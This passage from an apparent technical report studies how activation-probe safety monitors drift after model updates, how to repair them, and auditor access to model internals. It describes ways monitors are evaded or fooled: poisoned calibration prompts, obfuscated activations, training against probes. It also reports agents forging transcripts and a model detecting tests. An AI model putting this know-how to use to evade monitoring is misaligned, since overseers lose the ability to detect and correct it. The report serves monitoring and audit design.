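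A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many other directions, so the angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. AUROC also did not measure how many false positives the probes produced at their default threshold. They flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the models trained on reasoning.

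### A benchmark of frozen monitors

In June, Duan (2026) published the broadest test of stale monitors, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* He trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and prompts that a model should refuse. He then froze the probes and applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Some were forms of quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits. Others fine-tuned the model with a LoRA adapter, either kept separate or merged into the main weights. QLoRA trains such an adapter on an already compressed model.

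| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and random training sample. Compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour and fine-tuning to change it, which may explain the gap. Compression can still move activations measurably. Varshney (2026) found in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that 4-bit compression of a small Qwen model rotated its refusal direction by more than sampling noise could explain, but detected no movement at 8 bits.

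Across all updates, 57% of the personal-data probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. A small loss in AUROC could also come with a larger loss in recall at a strict threshold. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and how well the probe separated cases on the old model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for the best table of past averages. The advantage nearly disappeared for a model absent from the training data, though this was a weak test because there were only two models. Such predictions can help an operator decide which monitors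 to check first, but the operator still has to check them.

### The same ranking, different alarms

AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks cases, so it stays the same when a model update shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones average 2, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless cases and 37% of the harmful ones. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags 15% and 83%. If it subtracts 1, the threshold flags 0.04% and 9%. The AUROC is 0.92 in all three situations.

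In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this problem in real models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. The study's 18 main cases come from 16 updates to models with at most 9 billion parameters.

| Update | New false positive rate as a multiple of the old | Recall | AUROC |
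|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tülu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would increase false alarms on a million harmless sessions from about 10,000 to 151,000. (The multiple in the table is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates.) In the third case, the probe lost half its recall. AUROC fell by less than 0.006 in both cases, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

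In the study's first phase, nearly all the updates replaced a base model with a chat model, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second phase, which mostly covered updates to models that had already been fine-tuned, it doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. An operator's updates will usually resemble those in the second phase. But the phases also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

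Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves. Training on safety data moved the false positive rate much further from its target than training on general instructions did. The error was largest after only 25 training steps, so even a small update meant to make a model safer can disrupt its monitor. They suggest that safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe associates with harm.

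### Resetting the threshold

Four repairs need different data:

| Repair | Text to run through the new model | New harmful examples with labels | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the threshold | Harmless cases from the usual traffic | No | No |
| Retraining the probe | Harmful and harmless cases | Only if the old labels no longer apply | No |
| Aligning activations | Unlabelled text | No | Yes, or its saved activations |
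| Anchored probe | A few hundred shared texts | No | Only for the original training |

The simplest repair is to score stored harmless prompts on the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, this returned the average false positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine of Shire and Kim's first-phase cases. But recall may not return to its old level. In the Mistral case with the largest increase in false alarms, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

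A new threshold helps much less if the update has weakened the signal. In Varshney's artificial data, resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift in scores, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when harmful and harmless scores moved closer together. AUROC falls when the scores move closer together but not when they only shift, so an operator needs to measure both accuracy and AUROC to choose a repair.

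The harmless prompts must resemble the traffic for which the operator set the original threshold, and attackers must not be able to alter them. With a 1% threshold, only about ten of 1,000 prompts score above it. When Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold rose so far that the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Using unlabelled live traffic instead is riskier. One method keeps the share of traffic that raises an alarm the same before and after the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the two measurements, recall fell to 20–32%, because the method adjusted for the extra attacks as if the update had shifted the scores.

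### Retraining or aligning the activations

If the ranking has deteriorated, a developer can train a new probe by running the old labelled texts through the new model. In 42 of Duan's cases, this recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it.

The computation required is often manageable. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2, ten machines could process the Iris probe's training set in about four hours. Old labels for what a user asked for still apply, but labels for what the model will do next may not. For example, a probe that predicts refusals needs new labels because the new model may refuse different requests.

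Alignment avoids labels by converting new activations into the old format:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models and save both sets of activations.
2. Find the matrix *A* that makes the sum of |*A* · *x*new − *x*old|² as small as possible.
3. Multiply each new activation by *A* before giving it to the old probe.

In the two-dimensional example, *A* would rotate every activation back by 16°. For a linear probe, the developer can combine *A* with the probe's weights in advance, so the conversion adds no computation per token.

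Duan tested alignment on 216 combinations, of which 105 needed no repair. Alignment repaired the other 111. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as success, which is a lenient standard, but recovery was often nearly complete. The personal-data probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

A monitor with a good AUROC could again raise the wrong number of alarms. Shire and Kim aligned activations in 27 cases. When they used a flexible matrix and kept the old threshold, the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. Limiting the matrix to rotations and reflections reduced that to 13. An operator who aligns activations should therefore also reset the threshold.

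### Probes that measure angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, proposed a probe that can move to a different model, even one with more layers or longer vectors. They describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors:

1. Choose about 300 anchor texts and run them through the first model.
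2. For each anchor, join the activations from all layers into one long vector.
3. Do the same for each training example and calculate its angle to every anchor, where angle = arccos(*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)).
4. Train the probe on these 300 angles instead of the activations.
5. Run the anchors through the second model, calculate angles there and apply the same probe.

The angles between vectors don't change when all the vectors rotate together. In the earlier example, the harmful request (10, 5) is 18.4° from an anchor at (5, 5) before and after the rotation.

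The table compares anchored probes trained on the monitored model with probes trained on other models. For each transfer, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that worked best on other models with labels.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, trained on the same model | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Right option in MMLU questions | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
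| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| True option in TruthfulQA questions | 0.891 | 0.731 |

An ordinary probe moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance on the question-answering tasks, although the two models' vectors have the same length. Anchored probes can fail too. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785. In a related safety test on BeaverTails, AUROC dropped from 0.941 to 0.840, and recall at a 10% false positive rate dropped further, from 82% to 60%. A transferred probe could provide some protection while a developer collects labels for a new model, but the developer can only check whether the transfer worked by testing the probe on labelled data.

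The method also helped with smaller updates. After LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning, ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.048 to 0.081 in AUROC, while anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012. On the 3-billion-parameter version, ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 and anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042.

Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from before the update, so unchanging angles don't explain this result. Recomputing those activations on the updated model gave no consistent benefit. The anchored probe also combined six layers, while each ordinary probe used one, so some of the advantage may come from the extra layers. On the larger model, anchored probes that used only one layer did worse than ordinary probes in nearly every test.

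### Tests before an old monitor guards a new model

These results suggest a procedure that the shop, or the company that supplies its model, could follow before each release:

1. List everything that changed, including the weights, the number format, the prompt template and the default instructions. Check that the hook still copies the right vector.
2. Replay stored harmless sessions and count alarms at the old threshold. With 5,000 sessions and a 1% target, about 50 alarms are normal, and chance will usually keep the count between 36 and 64.
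3. Replay labelled harmful sessions and measure recall separately for each kind of harm.
4. Train a new probe on the same stored text and compare its AUROC with the old probe's.
5. Choose a repair from the results, set the threshold on one part of the harmless data, and measure the false positive rate on the rest. Measure recall again on harmful sessions that played no part in the repair.

| Test result | Likely problem | Repair |
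|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of alarms, AUROC unchanged | The scores have shifted | Reset the threshold |
| Lower AUROC, but a new probe does well | The signal has moved | Align or retrain, then reset the threshold |
| The new probe also does badly | The signal is weaker at this layer | Try other layers or another kind of monitor |
| Recall is low for one kind of harm | The update affected that kind most | Retrain with more examples of it |

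Counting alarms in step 2 is much more informative than checking AUROC alone. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim found that counting alarms on stored harmless prompts detected 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC detected 2%. Counting also produced a warning in 11% of the cases without such a change, so a borderline result needs more data.

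Step 3 is necessary because overall figures can hide poor detection of one kind of harm. Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update can weaken detection of one kind of harm without triggering either the AUROC rule or a check of the false positive rate. They caught every such case by testing with 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per kind of harm, but they designed this test after seeing the attack.

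Stored sessions contain the old model's answers, so the shop should also test sessions in which the new model writes its own. This matters most for probes that monitor answers. In a small comparison by Duan, AUROC fell after updates by 0.082 for probes that monitored answers and by 0.030 for probes that monitored prompts.

Developers also need new answers if they used the probe's score as a training reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. People or an independent monitor should label the new answers.

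Monitors built on sparse autoencoders need similar checks. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues) proposes that features remain relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns, so a rule's threshold can become wrong even if its meaning stays the same.

The first three steps may be enough for an update that only compresses the model, since Duan's probes lost so little accuracy. Any fine-tuning should trigger all five. If no repair meets its limits in time, the shop can keep the old model or rely on a text monitor until a new probe is ready.

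## Giving outside parties access to internal states

The online shop can run these tests only if it can read the model's activations. If it rents a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret, it has to trust the developer's account of how well the monitor works. Auditors and regulators have the same problem unless a contract or a law gives them access.

### Who can run a reader today

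| Party | What it can usually reach | Can it run its own reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, transcripts and training records | Yes |
| Company hosting an open-weight model | Weights, and the activations and transcripts of its own users | Yes |
| Customer of a closed model | Text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens | Only on another model |
| Researcher using a remote service | Activations of open-weight models on the researcher's own prompts | Yes |
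| Auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on the agreement |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Depends on the law |

A company that downloads an open-weight model can attach any hook to it, if it has the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Henry. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US government. NDIF lets researchers study a model's internal states without paying to run their own copy. A researcher writes code with the NNsight library and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a shared copy of the model and returns the values the researcher chose to save. NDIF hosts open-weight models, but a developer could offer auditors a similar service for a closed one.

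For customers of closed models, Henry suggests a "sidecar", a smaller open-weight model that processes the same text while a probe reads its activations. This could detect harm that is visible in the text, such as a request to send passwords to an outside server, but it could not reveal a hidden goal that exists only in the closed model's weights, because the sidecar has different weights.

### The argument for deeper access

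Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors deeper access to models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

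One argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals is that it helps them find failures faster. Suppose an auditor is looking for a 20-token ending that makes a harmful prompt succeed. If the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, changing just one token of the ending allows about 2.56 million variations, and a black-box auditor would have to try them one by one. An auditor with access to the internals can compute a gradient in a single forward and backward pass, use it to estimate how much each variation would raise the probability of a harmful answer, and then test only the most promising ones.

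This is a strong argument for access to gradients, but it has little bearing on reading activations. So far, decoding activations has added little to what a capable model can work out from the transcript. The better reasons to give auditors activations are that a model may have hidden goals or may recognise when it is being tested.

The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier illustrate the second reason. Henry reports that the model said it suspected a test in over 80% of the scenarios. An auditor with only the transcripts would have known about the suspicion, but not how the model would behave without it. Anthropic found out by steering the model away from this awareness. Even then, the model did no worse than its predecessor. Steering in random directions did not bring back any misbehaviour. To repeat the experiment, an auditor would need a hook that can change the model's internal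 states as well as read them.

Auditors also need access to models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company before release, for example by tampering with its successor. And some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether monitors cover every place the company uses the model, which an auditor can't check by examining the model alone.

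Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can have deeper access without holding the weights. A developer can let them run their own methods through a restricted interface or on its premises, under a contract that limits what they may take away. These arrangements are meant to address the usual objection that deeper access could leak the weights or other secrets.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside testers had some privileged access before the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had supported tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited chain of thought.

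In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

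These terms describe tools and working conditions but don't mention activations. If the risk teams' tools can read activations, METR could too, but this is an inference from the general promise of equal access.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say whether it considers a removal justified. The architecture category is relevant to interpretability hooks because a report on a probe might normally state which layer the probe reads and how long the vectors are.

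Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should receive.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four agreements on November 16. The table combines the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with OpenAI's own descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

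| Assessor | What it assesses | Main access named |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts of training and tests, monitoring records |
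| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with unedited chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

Only Goodfire's description mentions model internals. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's access may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than an audit written for outsiders would.

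The other three might still get activations indirectly. An assessor who can run arbitrary code on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can attach a hook, but one who can only sample from it gets only text. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models, but it is unclear from its published terms whether these can reach activations. METR's monitoring records could include scores from the probes that OpenAI runs on its internal agents. Those scores would show what the probes flagged but not what they missed.

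One question in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether a monitor could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its safeguards. Of the paper's questions, this is the one for which activations would be most useful. With only the written reasoning, Apollo could measure how often monitors catch plans that the model writes down. To investigate plans the model doesn't write down, Apollo would need other evidence, such as activations or changes in behaviour under controlled conditions.

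Even the access OpenAI announced is in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation and said discussions were continuing. The safety group Nightingale considers the access on offer too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it is supposed to check.

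Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks, starting in early December. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment for the pilot. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

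OpenAI also restricts assessors' conversations with its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

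Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a hook captured the wrong vector for a week. Apollo could report this if the saved scores showed it or OpenAI formally confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

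### The evidence after the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of the July break-in shows that working on a developer's premises isn't enough if the evidence no longer exists. According to Henry, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the transcripts and the message board the agents had used to communicate. METR could not query the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended for production, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

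Henry found that OpenAI's 51-page report, like METR's, doesn't contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". This suggests that neither investigation relied on activations, though someone may still have captured them.

If OpenAI had kept the weights available, the investigators could have rerun the transcripts and read the activations. For a model as large as Kimi K3, a copy of the weights at one byte per parameter takes up 2.8 TB, about a twelfth of what Goodfire needed to store one layer's activations for its training data. The agents' forgeries would still have been a problem, because rerunning a forged passage produces activations for the forged text. METR found minor forgeries and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. An agreement on outside access should therefore require the developer to keep the weights and a protected copy of the transcripts for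 a set time after an incident.

### Recovering a user's text from activations

A model's activations can contain everything a user wrote. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under common assumptions about a transformer's design and training, two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts on six language models and found no pair with the same activation.

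Their method, SipIt, recovers the text one token at a time. It needs the activations from one layer at every position and a copy of the model:

1. Run candidate tokens through the model until one produces the captured activation at position 1.
2. Keep that token and try candidates for position 2.
3. Continue until the last position.

Because attention runs only backwards, the activation at position 2 doesn't depend on any later token, so the search can recover the text one token at a time. For the shop's 60,000-token session and a vocabulary of 128,000, that takes at most 60,000 × 128,000 = 7.7 billion trials. Guessing the whole session at once would mean choosing among 128,000^60,000 possible texts. SipIt also uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, so it usually needs far fewer trials than the maximum.

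Less exact methods can also recover text from activations. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of a Llama 3 model, with a score of 86.9 out of 100 for matching the original tokens. One of their methods trains a separate model to translate activations back into text. None of the four defences they tested fully prevented recovery.

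Shuffling activations doesn't keep prompts private either. Some proposals for private computing send activations to an outside company in scrambled order. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered the original prompts almost perfectly from such data. Activation oracles pose the same risk when they reconstruct the input text.

A developer should protect saved activations as carefully as transcripts, because a user's passwords or medical history could be recoverable from the activations even after the transcript is deleted. Privacy is much less of an obstacle when an auditor uses invented prompts, because the activations contain no user's data.

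### Revealing the model's design

Raw activations also expose technical secrets. The length of an activation vector reveals the width of the model's residual stream, and capturing activations from every layer reveals the number of layers. A rival could train its own model to reproduce the activations, which provide thousands of target values per token.

An outside party can learn part of a model's design from its output scores alone. As in the logit lens, the scores are *W* · *h*, where *h* is now the final activation and *W* has one row per token. Suppose *h* has only two numbers and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The last score is then the sum of the other two for every prompt, and a customer who collected enough scores would notice this and conclude that *h* has two numbers. With a real model, the customer collects score vectors from thousands of prompts and counts how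 many are linearly independent. The count stops rising when it reaches the model's width, which is the length of *h*.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the width and the whole output layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then made the attack harder. The stolen layer was a small part of each model, but the experiment shows why developers hesitate to give customers full output scores.

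The monitor may also need to be kept secret. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's recall to zero, but as Henry points out, they needed access to the probe or control over training. A company that publishes its probe's weights so that outsiders can check them could therefore help attackers evade the probe.

### Raw activations, scores or a reader inside

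| What the developer allows | What an outsider can investigate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Export of raw activations | Nearly any question, with any reader | Users' text and model secrets leave the company |
| Scores from the developer's reader | How often an existing monitor raises alarms | The outsider has to trust the reader and the hook |
| The outsider's reader inside the developer's systems | New questions, within the limits of the interface | The reader's output can still leak information |

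Exporting raw activations makes sense for open-weight models and invented prompts. For real traffic to a closed model, the activations would need nearly as much protection as the weights and the users' conversations.

Scores are enough for some purposes. The shop, for example, might want only an alarm with each flagged request. But an auditor can't tell from a score whether the developer read the right layer or monitored all the traffic. To check coverage, the auditor could send 50 harmful test requests from ordinary accounts, without telling the team that runs the monitor, and look for them in the records. If the monitor covered only 90% of requests, chosen at random, the chance that the records contained all 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The test would miss an excluded group of users unless the auditor had accounts in that group.

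Sharing probe scores can also expose the activation itself. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and an outsider receives scores from probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the scores are 7 and 1, the activation must be (4, 3). In the same way, 4,096 independent linear scores determine an activation with 4,096 numbers exactly. A developer should therefore limit how many scores per token leave its systems. Fewer scores would prevent exact reconstruction, though each would still reveal the property its probe detects.

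The best compromise for an audit is to run the auditor's tool for reading internal states inside the developer's systems. The auditor chooses the layer and supplies the probe, the developer runs it on stored sessions, and only totals and error rates leave the developer's premises. The auditor should include some cases with known answers to check that the hook works. A decoder needs stricter rules than a probe because its descriptions may repeat what a user wrote. The auditor might therefore read them only on the premises.

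If the developer can copy the auditor's probe, it can train the next model to score well on it, deliberately or by accident. To guard against this, auditors could keep some probes and test prompts secret, or run them on hardware that hides them from the developer. Auditors would also need repeated access, because they would have to train new probes after each model update.

### Legal rights to access

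The access arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. Both companies link them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says that companies pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, the measure on monitoring after release requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

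- the most capable version of the model on the market, with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, if it has one
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures

A signatory can provide this access through an online interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. Activations are not among the three items, so a developer could meet this measure with an interface that returns only text. An appendix requires the evaluation teams to be qualified and have adequate resources. This allows for access to internals where a test needs it, but doesn't guarantee that every outside evaluator can attach a hook.

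The Code also requires independent external evaluations unless a signatory's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the signatory looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none.

The European Commission has stronger powers than private auditors. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to support a request for activations, though the article doesn't name them. The article doesn't require developers to keep hooks running or save activations in advance, so a request made after an incident might come too late to recover them.
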